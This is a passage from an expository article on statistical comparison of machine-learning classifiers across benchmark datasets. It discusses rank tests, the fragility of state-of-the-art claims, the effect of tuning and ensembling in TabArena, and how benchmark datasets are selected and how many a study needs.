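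He recommended starting with the Friedman test, which checks all the classifiers together. If *k* classifiers are equally good, each should have a mean rank near (*k* + 1)/2. The test measures how far the actual mean ranks *R* over *N* datasets spread around that value:

χ² = 12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × (sum of *R*² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4).

Demšar compares four versions of C4.5, the successor to the C4 program Holte used, on 14 datasets. Their mean ranks were 3.14 with default settings, 2.89 and 2.00 for the two versions with one setting tuned, and 1.96 with both tuned. The statistic is 9.28. If all four versions performed equally well, it would exceed about 7.8 less than 5% of the time, so they probably don't.

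To find out which ones differ, he recommended the Nemenyi test. Two classifiers differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = *q* × √(*k*(*k* + 1) / (6*N*)).

The value of *q* comes from a table and grows with the number of classifiers, because more pairs are compared. For four classifiers it is 2.569, which gives a critical difference of 1.25 on 14 datasets. The largest gap in the example is 1.18, so the Nemenyi test doesn't identify which versions differ, even though the Friedman test found that some do. For ten classifiers on 50 datasets, *q* is 3.164 and the critical difference is about 1.9, so classifiers with mean ranks of 4.0 and 5.8 would not differ significantly.

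A researcher who settles on a narrower question in advance needs a smaller gap in average rank for a significant result. If the only question is whether tuning improves on the default settings, there are three comparisons instead of six, and the critical difference falls to 1.16. That is low enough for the version with both settings tuned to be significantly better than the default.

Papers often show the outcome as a critical difference diagram, which places the classifiers on a line by mean rank and uses bars to join those that don't differ significantly. One bar may join the first classifier to the second and another the second to the third, although the first and third differ significantly. As Demšar points out, the data are then insufficient to place the second classifier, though the diagram is easily misread as showing that it belongs to both groups.

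### The objection to mean-rank tests

The Nemenyi test uses mean ranks, so its result for two classifiers can depend on which others are in the comparison. Statisticians had noted this problem as early as 1966. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed how it affects comparisons of classifiers.

In their first example, classifier A scores 50% on ten datasets and 80% on ten others, and B does the reverse. No test could separate the two from these results, and the *p*-value is 1 when only A and B are compared. When three more classifiers are added, the mean ranks of A and B differ by 1.5. This exceeds the test's threshold of about 1.4, so the difference between A and B counts as significant.

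Researchers can produce this effect without meaning to. Someone who proposes a new method often includes several weaker variants of it in the comparison. On datasets where the new method beats an older rival, the variants tend to beat the rival too, which lowers its rank further. Where the rival wins, the new method still ranks second, just ahead of its variants. With five variants, if the new method and the rival each win on half the datasets, the new method would have a mean rank of 1.5 and the rival 4.0.

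Including other classifiers in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two classifiers of clearly different quality on 20 datasets, together with three that were far better than both. A test of the two alone detected the difference 94% of the time, but the mean-rank test on all five detected it less than 5% of the time. Adding the three strong classifiers raised the gap in mean rank needed for significance without widening the gap between the two weaker ones.

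They found the same instability in real results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets. Naive Bayes and an extension of it, hidden naive Bayes, differed significantly when the study also included a decision tree and another relative of naive Bayes, but not when it included two versions of the decision tree instead. The other five classifiers form ten possible pairs, and the difference was significant with seven of them.

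Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the scores of the two classifiers being compared. The sign test counts how many datasets each one wins. On 14 datasets, a classifier needs 11 wins for significance at the 5% level. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative size of the gaps between their scores. It ranks the gaps from smallest to largest, ignoring which classifier won, and adds up the ranks of each classifier's wins. In the five-dataset example, A's three small wins share ranks 1 to 3 and total 6, while B's two large wins share ranks 4 and 5 and total 9. B is ahead on this test despite having fewer wins. Five datasets are too few for significance, however. For the two versions of naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon test gives *p* = 0.0002 whatever other classifiers the study contains.

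Running many pairwise tests again raises the risk of chance findings, so researchers still have to correct for the number of pairs. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by that number, which gives about 0.8% for the six pairs among four classifiers. The number of other classifiers therefore still affects the result for a given pair, but their scores no longer do. García and Herrera (2008) proposed more powerful procedures for comparing every classifier with every other.

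Pairwise tests can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three classifiers finish in the order A, B, C on a third of the datasets, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two-thirds of the datasets. With enough datasets, all three results would be significant. All three classifiers would have the same mean rank.

### Different winners from the same published results

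Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, applied several rules to the published results of three large studies. The first, TabZilla, is a suite of 36 difficult datasets with results for 19 methods. The second is the 2014 study, from which Painsky used only the 51 programs in the Weka package to avoid counting the same method several times. The third, by Shmuel and colleagues, compared 20 methods on 111 datasets.

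| Study | Most first places | Borda count | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabZilla | CatBoost, XGBoost, LightGBM | CatBoost, XGBoost, ResNet | CatBoost, LightGBM, ResNet |
| 2014 study, Weka programs | Rotation forest, Random Committee, END | Rotation forest, LibLINEAR, END | Rotation forest, Classification via Regression, LibLINEAR |
| Shmuel and colleagues | AutoGluon, support vector machine, ResNet | AutoGluon, ResNet, LightGBM | CatBoost, AutoGluon, ResNet |

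The Borda and Bradley-Terry rules produce a different top three in every study. In the third study, one rule ranks AutoGluon (a program that trains and combines many models) first and the other ranks CatBoost first. Rotation forest ranks first among the Weka programs under every rule, although it ranked 15th among all 179 programs in the original study.

The disagreements are odd because pairwise Bradley-Terry and Borda must give the same order on complete results. For TabZilla, they probably disagree because only the top three methods on each dataset were available. That can't fully explain the third study, where mean rank puts CatBoost second and Borda puts ResNet second. Mean rank and Borda would agree if both used the same complete ranks, so Painsky may have computed them from different parts of the rankings, or treated ties and missing results differently. The table is therefore better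 evidence that such details can change a ranking than that the two rules favour different kinds of classifier.

Painsky estimates how likely each method is to come first on a future dataset. The estimate gives some weight to second and third places, because the share of first places alone ignores near misses. On TabZilla, for example, CatBoost and XGBoost had equally many first places, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost five times. Painsky chooses the weights by leaving out one dataset at a time and predicting its winner. The resulting estimate ranks XGBoost first.

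The gain in prediction is small. On TabZilla datasets Painsky had set aside, the average log-loss fell from 1.86 with first places alone to 1.78, so the typical probability given to the actual winner rose from about 16% to 17%. The improvements on the other two studies were smaller. Painsky also advises researchers to leave out methods with no serious chance of winning, since a larger field makes the ranking noisier.

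### How much evidence a state-of-the-art claim needs

Authors often call a method "state of the art" when it has the best average score. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers take this to mean more than a high average, and tests three things readers might expect. The method should win on more than 60% of the datasets, its average lead should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its leads across datasets, and its lead should remain when the most favourable fifth of the datasets is removed. Oh calls a comparison fragile if the method with the better average fails at least one of these checks.

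In the five-dataset example, B's average is 1.4 points higher, or about 0.4 standard deviations. This lead disappears only if both datasets that B won are removed. B passes these two checks but fails the first, because it won only 40% of the datasets.

Oh applied the checks to the 20 entries with the best average scores for each of TabArena's three task types, using results from December 2025. Regression means predicting a number instead of a class. Each column covers 190 pairs:

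| | Two classes | More than two classes | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 30 | 8 | 13 |
| Won too few datasets | 37.9% | 41.6% | 46.8% |
| Lead too small for its variation | 27.9% | 43.7% | 3.2% |
| Lead depended on too few datasets | 58.9% | 51.6% | 54.7% |
| Fragile (failed at least one check) | 61.1% | 58.9% | 58.4% |
| Significant on the Wilcoxon test | 43.7% | 7.4% | 38.4% |

For every task type, more than half of the pairs were fragile. The choice of 60% for the win rate hardly matters, since lowering it to 50% still leaves 55% to 59% of the pairs fragile. On two-class problems, the top two entries differed by only 0.0001 in average ROC AUC.

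TabArena ranks by Elo, whereas Oh looked at average scores, so these figures don't show that TabArena's own ranking is equally fragile. The regression column is especially doubtful. Oh appears to have averaged errors in each dataset's original units, so a dataset of house prices could outweigh all the others. If a single dataset accounted for the whole difference between two methods, the lead would be 1/√13, or 0.28, standard deviations, which matches the average Oh reports. A single dominant dataset would explain why so few regression pairs failed the second check and why so many depended on a few datasets.

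Oh accepts that an average score can help someone find a good method, but objects to using it to claim general superiority. Oh suggests that authors instead write "ranks first on this benchmark" and report the win rate and the size of the lead, which they can calculate without new experiments.

### Detectable differences and differences that matter

A significant result means that luck alone would rarely produce such a lead, not that the lead is large. Demšar imagines an algorithm that beats another on every one of 1,000 datasets, though never significantly on any one of them. Luck could hardly explain such a record. But if the lead were 0.01 percentage points each time, a lender who switched to the better algorithm would make only one more correct decision in every 10,000.

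Conversely, a study with few datasets can easily miss a useful difference. Only 7% of the pairs in TabArena's multi-class column differed significantly, but the column covers just eight datasets, so this is weak evidence that the other 93% perform alike.

Oh divides the lead by its standard deviation, which shows how large the lead is relative to its variation between datasets, but not whether it is large enough to matter. Even a lead of 0.01 points scores 2 if its standard deviation is 0.005 points, and anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

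Whether a lead matters depends on what the predictions are for, as Wainer said of his threshold of 1.12 percentage points. With a classifier that is less accurate by that much, a lender with 200 applications a year would get about two more decisions wrong, and might well accept that if the classifier were simpler or faster. A lender with 100,000 applications would get 1,120 more wrong.

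## When a tested program stands for a method

A benchmark study tests particular programs with particular settings, but its conclusions are usually about methods. In the 2014 study, the leading random forests had 500 trees each. TabArena's random forest averages the predictions of eight smaller forests of 50 trees, each forest trained on a different part of the training data. Both are random forests, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

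### One setting and twenty places

Bagnall and Cawley (2017), in *On the Use of Default Parameter Settings in the Empirical Evaluation*, traced a large gap between two random forest programs in the 2014 ranking to a single setting, the number of columns considered at each split. Untuned, the program from R ranked fifth, while the one from Weka ranked 25th, barely ahead of a linear support vector machine. Both grew 500 trees. For a dataset with *m* columns, R's program considered √*m* at each split and Weka's considered log₂(*m* + 1), which is 10 versus about 7 for 100 columns. The R forest was more accurate on 77 datasets and the Weka forest on 28. When Bagnall and Cawley set Weka's program to use √*m*, its results no longer differed significantly from R's.

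Support vector machines were far more sensitive to their settings. On the same 121 datasets, Bagnall and Cawley compared a linear with a Gaussian kernel, using Weka's program for both. With default settings, the linear kernel won on 101 datasets and lost on 12, with an average lead of more than 12 percentage points. When they tuned both by cross-validation on the training data, the Gaussian kernel won on 77 datasets, with an average lead of 2.8 points. Tuning added 1.8 points to the linear kernel's accuracy and 16.5 to the Gaussian kernel's.

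The researchers acknowledge that they tuned the Gaussian kernel over 625 combinations of settings and the linear kernel over only 25. That may account for some of the final 2.8 points, but hardly for a gain of 16.5 points, which mostly reflects how badly Weka's defaults suited the Gaussian kernel.

Poor settings for the older methods can make a new one look good. Bagnall and Cawley illustrate this with real results and a fictional inventor, who compares a new classifier (really a simple neural network) with three established ones and sets all the hyperparameters of the three to 1. The new classifier gets the best mean rank. When an assistant repeats the experiment but tunes the established classifiers on every dataset, the new one ranks last. No one in the story cheats, but researchers usually know their own method better than its rivals, and Bagnall and Cawley say they have seen this kind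 of bias repeatedly.

### What TabArena runs under each name

Erickson and colleagues tried to avoid such unfair comparisons in TabArena by involving the methods' developers. TabArena started with 16 methods: six based on trees, five neural networks trained from scratch on each dataset, three tabular foundation models, and two simple baselines. For seven of them, the developers supplied or agreed to the search space (the range of hyperparameter values to try). For another seven, including random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the team built it from earlier studies and their own experiments. The remaining two, the foundation models TabICL and TabDPT, ran only with default settings.

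For each tunable method, the team tested the default configuration and 200 others drawn at random from the search space. They scored each configuration by eight-fold cross-validation within the training data, which produces eight trained models. For most methods, they averaged the eight models' predictions on the test set. The foundation models instead make one set of predictions from all the training data.

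Each method can have up to three results. "Default" uses the default configuration, and "tuned" the one with the best cross-validation score. "Tuned and ensembled" combines several configurations by post-hoc ensembling. In each of 40 steps, an algorithm adds the configuration that most reduces the cross-validation error of the combined predictions. It can pick a configuration more than once, so one picked ten times gets a quarter of the weight.

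All of these choices come between a method's name and its score:

| Choice | In TabArena |
|---|---|
| Software version | Newest released weights for TabICL and TabDPT, not those from the original papers |
| Search space | From developers where possible; for CatBoost, trees of 4 to 8 levels, among other settings |
| Tuning budget | Default plus 200 random configurations, with up to an hour for each |
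| Validation | Eight-fold cross-validation within the training data |
| Preprocessing | Shared cleaning, then steps specific to the method; random forest gets 0 for every missing value |
| Ensembling | Average of eight models for most methods, then optionally of several configurations |
| Datasets beyond a method's limits | Left out, or given the score of a default random forest |

Even the "default" settings in a benchmark can differ from those a user gets on installing the software. TabDPT's code uses 128 training rows as context for a prediction by default, but the team raised the number to 1,024 because 128 had performed poorly in preliminary experiments. They also switched off an option in RealMLP that its developers recommend only when accuracy is the measure.

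### The order under three regimes

These are the 2025 Elo ratings for seven of the methods, on the scale where a default random forest has 1000:

| Method | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1238 | 1342 | 1564 |
| TabM (neural network) | 1343 | 1447 | 1541 |
| LightGBM | 1197 | 1446 | 1527 |
| CatBoost | 1427 | 1469 | 1482 |
| XGBoost | 1225 | 1404 | 1440 |
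| ModernNCA (neural network) | 1294 | 1396 | 1425 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1149 | 1197 |

CatBoost leads under ordinary tuning, but RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM overtake it after post-hoc ensembling. RealMLP changes the most, rising from sixth of the seven when tuned to first when ensembled. When tuned, it is 85 points behind even an untuned CatBoost. The choice between CatBoost and RealMLP therefore depends on whether a study stops at tuning or goes on to ensembling, even with the same datasets and trained models.

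Ensembling adds 222 points to RealMLP's rating, 81 to LightGBM's and 13 to CatBoost's. Averaging helps most when models make different errors, and the errors of neural networks may vary more with their settings than those of boosted trees do. But LightGBM and CatBoost are both boosted trees, so the kind of method can't fully explain the differences. LightGBM's search space might contribute, since it allows 2 to 200 leaves per tree and includes an option for more random splits, which could make its configurations more varied.

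Most of these ratings are uncertain by 40 to 75 points in either direction, so the order of the top few could be wrong. In significance tests by Erickson and colleagues, the leading group always contained at least one neural network and one boosted-tree method. RealMLP's gain from ensembling is too large to be explained by the uncertainty in the ratings.

The validation scheme also affects the ranking. Erickson and colleagues tested tuning and ensembling the methods with a single validation split instead of eight-fold cross-validation. Every method did much worse, and the comparison shifted in favour of methods that combine several models internally, as TabM does. A single split makes the choice of configuration noisier and removes the benefit of averaging eight models. Losing that benefit matters less for a method that does its own averaging. Eight of the 13 earlier benchmark studies they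 reviewed had used a single validation split, so those rankings may have the same bias.

A larger search can even make a method perform worse. ModernNCA's ensemble performed best with 25 configurations and declined with more, because the selection algorithm increasingly chose configurations that did well on the validation data by luck. With all configurations available, ModernNCA ranked first on the validation data but sixth on the test data. RealMLP began to beat the boosted trees only with 25 or more configurations. The number of configurations a study uses can therefore also affect which method leads.

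### Datasets a method cannot handle

TabPFNv2, one of the foundation models, accepted at most 10,000 training rows, 500 columns and ten classes, which ruled out 18 of TabArena's 51 datasets. It was clearly the best method on the other 33. Erickson and colleagues also published a leaderboard for all 51 datasets, giving TabPFNv2 the default random forest's score on each of the 18 it could not run on. On that leaderboard, TabPFNv2 was rated 1405 even after tuning and ensembling, below default CatBoost, though it still came first on 11 datasets, more than any other entry.

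They chose the default random forest as a fast baseline that was weak, but not unreasonably so. The rating is effectively for using TabPFNv2 where it runs and the default random forest everywhere else. A sensible user would fall back on something better, such as CatBoost, which would raise the combination's rating. The lender has 1,000 loans, well within the limits, so the results on the 33 datasets are more relevant. A bank with 100,000 loans could not have used this version of TabPFNv2 on the whole table.

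The one-hour time limit had less effect, since fewer than 1% of each method's configurations reached it. But TabM and ModernNCA ran on graphics processors. On ordinary processors, the limit would have cut short about 16% of their runs and probably lowered their scores. Someone without a graphics processor can expect these two methods to take longer or perform worse than they did on the leaderboard.

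### Defaults, equal budgets or full potential

Researchers disagree about which settings make a comparison fair. The best argument for default settings is that many people never change them. If an analyst at the lender has one afternoon, they need a method that works immediately, and default CatBoost is a good candidate. It trained in about seven seconds per 1,000 rows and has a higher rating than either XGBoost or RealMLP has after tuning over 200 configurations.

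Tuning does not always help. In *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020) measured on 59 datasets how much performance users lose by leaving a hyperparameter at its default. For some hyperparameters, tuning beat the default by no more than a set margin, and in some cases the default did better than a short search.

Default settings belong to the software rather than the method, as the two random forests of 2014 illustrate, and a developer can change them in the next release. In *Tunability*, Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018) proposed deriving defaults from data, and did so for six algorithms using results on 38 datasets. This makes a default less arbitrary, but it also means the settings have already been tuned on other people's data.

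Methods with similar default results can also differ greatly in how much work produced those results. A foundation model needs no tuning on a new table partly because its developers trained it on so many others. *TabPack* (2026) presents a neural network method that normally combines many hyperparameter configurations. In TabArena's default category, the method beat everything except the foundation models, but most of its competitors had only one configuration each. For this test, its developers also changed how it chooses which configurations to combine, because the change improved its results on TabArena's classification tasks.

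If one method gets 500 tuning attempts and another gets five, the result partly measures how much each was tuned. Equal budgets reduce this problem, which is why Wainer capped the tuning of every method. A fixed budget also suits a team with a fixed amount of computing time.

Whether two methods get equal tuning depends on whether it is measured in configurations or in time. TabArena gave every tunable method 201 configurations. On CPUs, running them all took LightGBM about 417 seconds per 1,000 rows and RealMLP about 6,565. In LightGBM's time, RealMLP would have finished about 13 configurations, and it needs at least 25 to pull ahead of the boosted trees. If both had been limited to that time, LightGBM would probably have come out ahead.

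The size of the tuning budget also matters, as *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) demonstrates for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. With up to 16 trials, tuning only the learning rate of the optimizer Adam gave better average results on all the classification tasks than tuning all its hyperparameters. With more trials, tuning everything did better on three of the tasks. Reporting performance at several budgets, as Erickson and colleagues do for TabArena, is more informative because a single budget would hide such changes.

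TabArena's headline ranking follows a third standard. According to the TabArena code repository, the aim is to represent methods at their "peak potential". This makes sense if the question is what a method can achieve, because results from a bad configuration are little evidence of that. It suits organizations for which a small improvement justifies a lot of computing, such as a bank that scores millions of applications, but the computing can take a long time. The RealMLP ensemble took almost two hours to train per 1,000 rows. It took ten seconds to predict the same number, while default CatBoost took 0.08 seconds.

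"Peak" also overstates what any study can establish. The ratings reflect the best results from 200 random configurations within chosen ranges, without feature engineering (building new columns from existing ones). Erickson and colleagues say that feature engineering could change the order. Having developers contribute search spaces reduces the problem of unequal skill but doesn't remove it, because the older methods still depended on the TabArena team's own experiments.

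No single standard suits every user, and researchers who publish all three results don't have to choose one. If the lender plans to tune one method and use the best configuration, the tuned column is the relevant one regardless of the headline ranking, and CatBoost leads that column.

### How methods get into a study

Fernández-Delgado and colleagues included nearly everything they could run, while TabArena is more selective. Someone who proposes a method must supply public code, default settings and a search space, and the method must do well on a reduced version of the benchmark with one train-test split per dataset. The maintainers review the code, and two of them must approve the addition. They may later drop a method that newer ones consistently outperform.

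This keeps out broken or neglected programs, but it also makes the leaderboard an unrepresentative sample of all methods. A method with a mediocre rank may still be better than most published methods, and a method's absence is not evidence against it. The original 16 include no support vector machine, although support vector machines were in the leading group in 2014, so the lender can't learn from the 2025 results whether one would still be competitive.

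A method is also more likely to supply the winner if more of its variants are entered. Suppose a study tests one program for each of ten equally good methods, so that each has a 10% chance of coming first. If the developers of one method enter four more variants, and luck affects all 14 programs independently, that method's chance of supplying the winner rises to 5/14, or 36%. The effect is smaller in practice because variants of one method tend to do well or badly on the same datasets. With a correlation of 0.9 between the variants' scores, and assuming the scores are normally distributed, the chance still rises from 10% to about 16%.

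If the variants differ in quality, the method has a further advantage, because the best of five designs is usually better than a single design. Anyone who uses the winning program benefits from this, but it doesn't show that the method is better in general, because the other methods might have improved just as much with five attempts. Entering several variants can also hurt each one's results, because near-copies take first places from one another. Each random forest in the 2014 study probably had fewer first places than it would have had as the only random forest entered.

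TabArena includes five neural networks trained from scratch but only three standard boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). A fourth boosting method, designed to be easy to interpret, was never near the top. If all eight programs were equally good and their ratings differed only by independent random errors, the best of five would beat the best of three by about a third of a standard deviation on average, or roughly 10 Elo points here. RealMLP's lead over LightGBM is 37 points, so the larger number of neural networks could explain about a quarter of it, and the uncertainty in the two ratings could explain the rest.

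## What a collection of datasets represents, and how many are enough

The choice of datasets can decide a comparison as easily as the choice of settings. In the 2014 study, the parallel random forest and the best support vector machine each beat the other on more than 50 datasets. Someone could therefore make either classifier win every time by picking 50 datasets on which it did better, and the difference would be highly statistically significant.

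Researchers can choose a biased set of datasets without meaning to. Macià and Bernadó-Mansilla (2014) argue in *Towards UCI+* that unsupported assumptions bias many claims that improved algorithms are superior, and they trace part of the problem to how researchers select datasets from the UCI repository. They recommend a new repository that would contain a representative sample of real problems and some artificial datasets, and would record the properties of each dataset.

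### Representative of what

A suite can only represent a particular target population, meaning the real tasks researchers want their conclusions to apply to. The lender's target population might be loan records with a few hundred to a few thousand rows. For a company that sells prediction software, the target population is whatever tables its customers have. The same suite could represent the first population well and the second badly.

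No list exists of all the tasks in the population, so researchers can't draw datasets from it at random. If they could, one classifier's average lead over another in the suite would differ from its average lead in the population only by chance. It also isn't obvious how to count tasks. A bank's fraud model that checks millions of payments and a student's one-off project each count as one dataset in a benchmark study.

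A more practical standard is that the suite should match the population in the properties that affect the comparison. If a method's lead depends on the number of columns, the suite should have about the same mix of narrow and wide tables as the population. However, researchers don't know all of these properties in advance.

Matteucci, Arzamasov and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Experimental Studies*, ask researchers to state which conditions they hold fixed and which they want their results to generalize across. A bank comparing classifiers on its own records holds the dataset fixed, while a benchmark study varies it. Matteucci and colleagues also distinguish significance from generalizability, since a result that is significant on the datasets tested may not hold on others.

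### How datasets reach a repository

Public repositories are convenience samples. They contain the data that people happened to have, could legally share and thought worth uploading. The performance of existing methods probably affects which datasets are published and reused. A team whose classifier predicts well can write a paper and has a reason to publish the data, while data from failed projects often goes unpublished. Other researchers then reuse the datasets that show differences between the methods they know. The strength of these effects is hard to measure because there is no record of the unpublished datasets.

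Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018) write in *Random forest versus logistic regression* that researchers, including themselves before this study, have mostly chosen datasets by criteria that nobody else can see. They also suspect that researchers sometimes drop datasets after seeing disappointing results. Most researchers wouldn't think of this as cheating, but it biases the comparison.

Many datasets in the repositories are also old. When Erickson and colleagues reviewed datasets for TabArena, they found publication dates for 142 that were too small to include, and only four of these had appeared after 2010. Many seemed to come from textbooks and tutorials. At least 16 others contained handwritten digits or letters, which people now classify with methods designed for images.

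Researchers give most of their attention to a few datasets, which *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) lists among the faults of current practice. If twenty studies all include the German credit data and agree on which method predicts it best, that is little evidence about which method would predict best for other lenders.

### Random forests against logistic regression

Couronné and colleagues modeled their study on clinical trials, in which researchers state the criteria for admitting patients. They compared random forests under default settings with logistic regression, starting from the roughly 20,000 datasets then on OpenML. They kept two-class problems and removed datasets with missing values, obvious simulations, duplicates, tables with more columns than rows, and files that would not load. This left 273 datasets. Eight took too long to run. On another 22, one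 of the methods failed because of columns with too many categories, or with categories that appeared only in the test data.

The forest was more accurate on 69% of the remaining 243 datasets. Its average lead was 2.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.8.

The random forest's lead over logistic regression depended on which datasets Couronné and colleagues counted. The forest did comparatively poorly on datasets with fewer than five columns and beat logistic regression on wider ones. The two methods hardly differed when there were more than 100 rows per column, but the forest was well ahead when there were ten or fewer. Couronné and colleagues warn that such properties tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which matters. To isolate the effect of the number of columns, they took one biomedical dataset with 11,183 rows and repeatedly kept a random selection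 of its columns. Logistic regression was ahead when they kept very few, and the forest overtook it as they kept more.

The lender has 1,000 loans and three columns, so its table belongs to the groups in which the forest had little or no advantage. Random forests would have looked much weaker in a study limited to such tables. The subject of the data seemed to matter less, since the forest's lead on the 67 datasets from biology and medicine was only slightly smaller than on the rest.

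The exclusions also limit how widely the 69% applies. Real tables often have missing values, and a lender's table that recorded each applicant's postcode might have been among the 22 failures. Couronné and colleagues accept that their datasets do not, strictly speaking, represent any population, and that their conclusions depend on the set they used. The advantage of their approach is that readers can see the criteria and judge whether their own data would have qualified.

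### TabArena: 51 datasets chosen by hand

Erickson and colleagues wanted TabArena to represent realistic prediction tasks on small and medium-sized tables. They gathered every dataset from 13 earlier benchmark studies, 1,053 in all after merging identical names, and two of them checked each one by hand. Only 51 met all the criteria:

| Requirement | Examples of what failed it |
|---|---|
| A task not already in the suite | 254 alternative versions of other datasets, including 118 generated from physics equations |
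| Data that is tabular by nature | Features extracted from images, text or audio |
| Real observations | Data from a formula or a simulation |
| A real prediction task | Surveys and other data that nobody had used for prediction in practice |
| 500 to 250,000 training rows | Many small teaching datasets; none failed only for being too large |
| Sound data of known origin | Columns that reveal the answer; files with no documented history |
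| A suitable licence and automatic download | Many datasets from Kaggle competitions |
| No obvious ethical problem | The Boston housing data |
| A random split that suits the task | 68 datasets that needed a temporal or grouped split |

The reviewers stopped at the first clear reason to reject a dataset, so they did not count how often each problem occurred overall.

Few datasets from earlier suites passed the review: nine of the 72 tasks in OpenML-CC18 and 39 of the 300 datasets in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets*. Erickson and colleagues also found that studies had used different data under the same name, with columns missing or even a different column to predict, so two studies' results for a dataset were often not comparable.

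Careful checking makes the datasets more realistic, but it doesn't turn them into a random sample. The licence requirement, for example, protects users of the benchmark from legal trouble, but it removed datasets that were otherwise well suited. Checking also can't add the records that banks and hospitals keep private. Four of the 51 datasets, including the German credit data, concern whether borrowers repay, so the lender's kind of task is at least present. Nobody knows how common such tasks are in practice, so we can't tell whether four is too many or too few.

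The last requirement in the table most affects what TabArena represents. More than half of the 119 datasets that met all the other criteria needed a temporal or grouped split, so TabArena's results apply to a minority of the realistic tasks its curators found. Erickson and colleagues say they left the excluded datasets for later versions.

### OmniTabBench: 3,030 datasets chosen by program

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, took the opposite approach. They argue that suites with fewer than 100 datasets are too small and invite selection bias, so they collected everything they could from OpenML and UCI, along with whatever Kaggle returned for the search "machine learning". Checking so many by hand was impractical. They had a language model read each dataset's description and column names, then applied fixed rules:

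| Step | Datasets left |
|---|---|
| Collected | 8,558 |
| Removed images, text and other fields | 5,975 |
| Kept classification and regression tasks | 5,613 |
| Removed datasets with no clear column to predict | 5,440 |
| Kept 5 to 2,000 columns and 100 to 2 million rows | 5,012 |
| Removed duplicates | 3,847 |
| Removed tasks that were too easy or too hard | 3,030 |

Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the language model's answers matched a person's. Their example of a finished record, a year of hourly readings from air-quality sensors in an Italian city, gives some reason for concern. The description says that −200 marks a missing measurement, yet the record lists no missing values. Unless a later step corrected this, the models had to treat −200 as a real concentration. They also split every dataset at random, so the training data could include readings from two and four o'clock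 on the same day as a test reading from three o'clock. Someone using the sensors would have to predict later hours from earlier ones. A single example can't show how common such errors are, but a curator who read the description would probably have caught both.

The last step, which removed 817 datasets, is the most questionable because it used the scores of methods in the comparison. Jiang and colleagues ran LightGBM, RealMLP, a simple neural network and the foundation model TabPFN on each dataset, and kept the dataset if at least one of the four scored between 0.1 and 0.9. The score for classification was F1, which combines the share of a class's members that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. The score for regression was R², the share of variation in the target that the model explains.

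Suppose that LightGBM, RealMLP and TabPFN all score about 0.95 on a dataset. The rule removes the dataset if the simple network also scores 0.95, but keeps it if the network scores 0.7. Removing easy datasets only when the simple network does as well as the others makes the network look worse than it would on the full collection. The rule can also remove some of the best results of methods outside the four. For example, if XGBoost scored 0.4 on a dataset where all four scored below 0.1, the rule would remove that dataset.

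Such cases may be rare, and the filter is useful because a score near zero can mean that the language model chose the wrong column to predict. But the upper limit of 0.9 is low, since many useful real tasks are that predictable and a better method might still halve the errors. TabArena's curators excluded an easy dataset only if a method was consistently perfect on it or several methods tied exactly for the best score, and after their other checks they found no such dataset. Jiang and colleagues do not report results on the 817 removed datasets, which would show how much the filter matters.

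### How many datasets a comparison needs

Even a representative suite can give the wrong ranking by chance if it is small. Jiang and colleagues drew 20 random subsets of each size from OmniTabBench and ranked eight methods on each subset. TabPFN had the best average rank, but on subsets of fewer than 50 datasets, another neural network or a boosted-tree method occasionally ranked first. The ranking stabilized as the subsets grew.

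Part of that settling was inevitable. Large subsets of one collection share most of their datasets, so they have to agree. Fifty isn't a general threshold either, since the number needed depends on how far apart the methods are and how much the gap varies between datasets. Couronné and colleagues give a formula for two methods. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference *δ* at the 5% significance level, a study needs about

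*M* = 7.85 × *σ*² / *δ*²

datasets, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the difference across datasets. In their own results, *σ* was 6.7 percentage points of accuracy. With that value, the formula gives these numbers:

| Average difference to detect | Datasets needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 15 |
| 2 points | 89 |
| 1 point | 353 |
| 0.5 points | 1,410 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many datasets. Two similar methods, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, would probably have a smaller *σ* and need fewer datasets for the same difference, but the difference between them is usually smaller too. With *σ* at 6.7 points, TabArena's 51 datasets would be enough to reliably detect an average difference of about 2.6 points, and OmniTabBench's 3,030 would be enough for a difference of about 0.3 points.

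The second figure assumes that the 3,030 datasets are independent of one another. OmniTabBench's check for duplicates compares column names, the numbers of rows and columns, and the distribution of the column to predict, and removes a dataset only if all of these match exactly. A copy with one row missing or one column renamed would pass. So would many datasets generated from the same formula with different constants, unless another step removed them. Near-copies add little information. If the datasets came in groups of ten, and the differences between two methods had a correlation of 0.8 within each group, 3,030 datasets would be worth only about 370 independent ones. (These figures are invented, since Jiang and colleagues do not estimate the overlap.)

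Couronné and colleagues point out that the more narrowly researchers define a task, the harder it is to find enough datasets for it. A benchmark study of small consumer-loan tables would match the lender's task, but it might have only four or five datasets, too few to detect any but a very large difference between classifiers.

### When a whole ranking repeats

The formula covers only two methods and one average. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, consider the whole ranking and ask how many datasets two teams would each have to draw at random to be likely to get similar results.

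Each dataset gives one ranking of the methods. Matteucci and Neumann score the similarity of two rankings as e^(−*d*), where *d* is the share of pairs of methods that the rankings put in a different order. Identical rankings score 1, and completely reversed ones score 0.37. The distance between two studies is then

√(average similarity within study 1 + average similarity within study 2 − 2 × average similarity between them).

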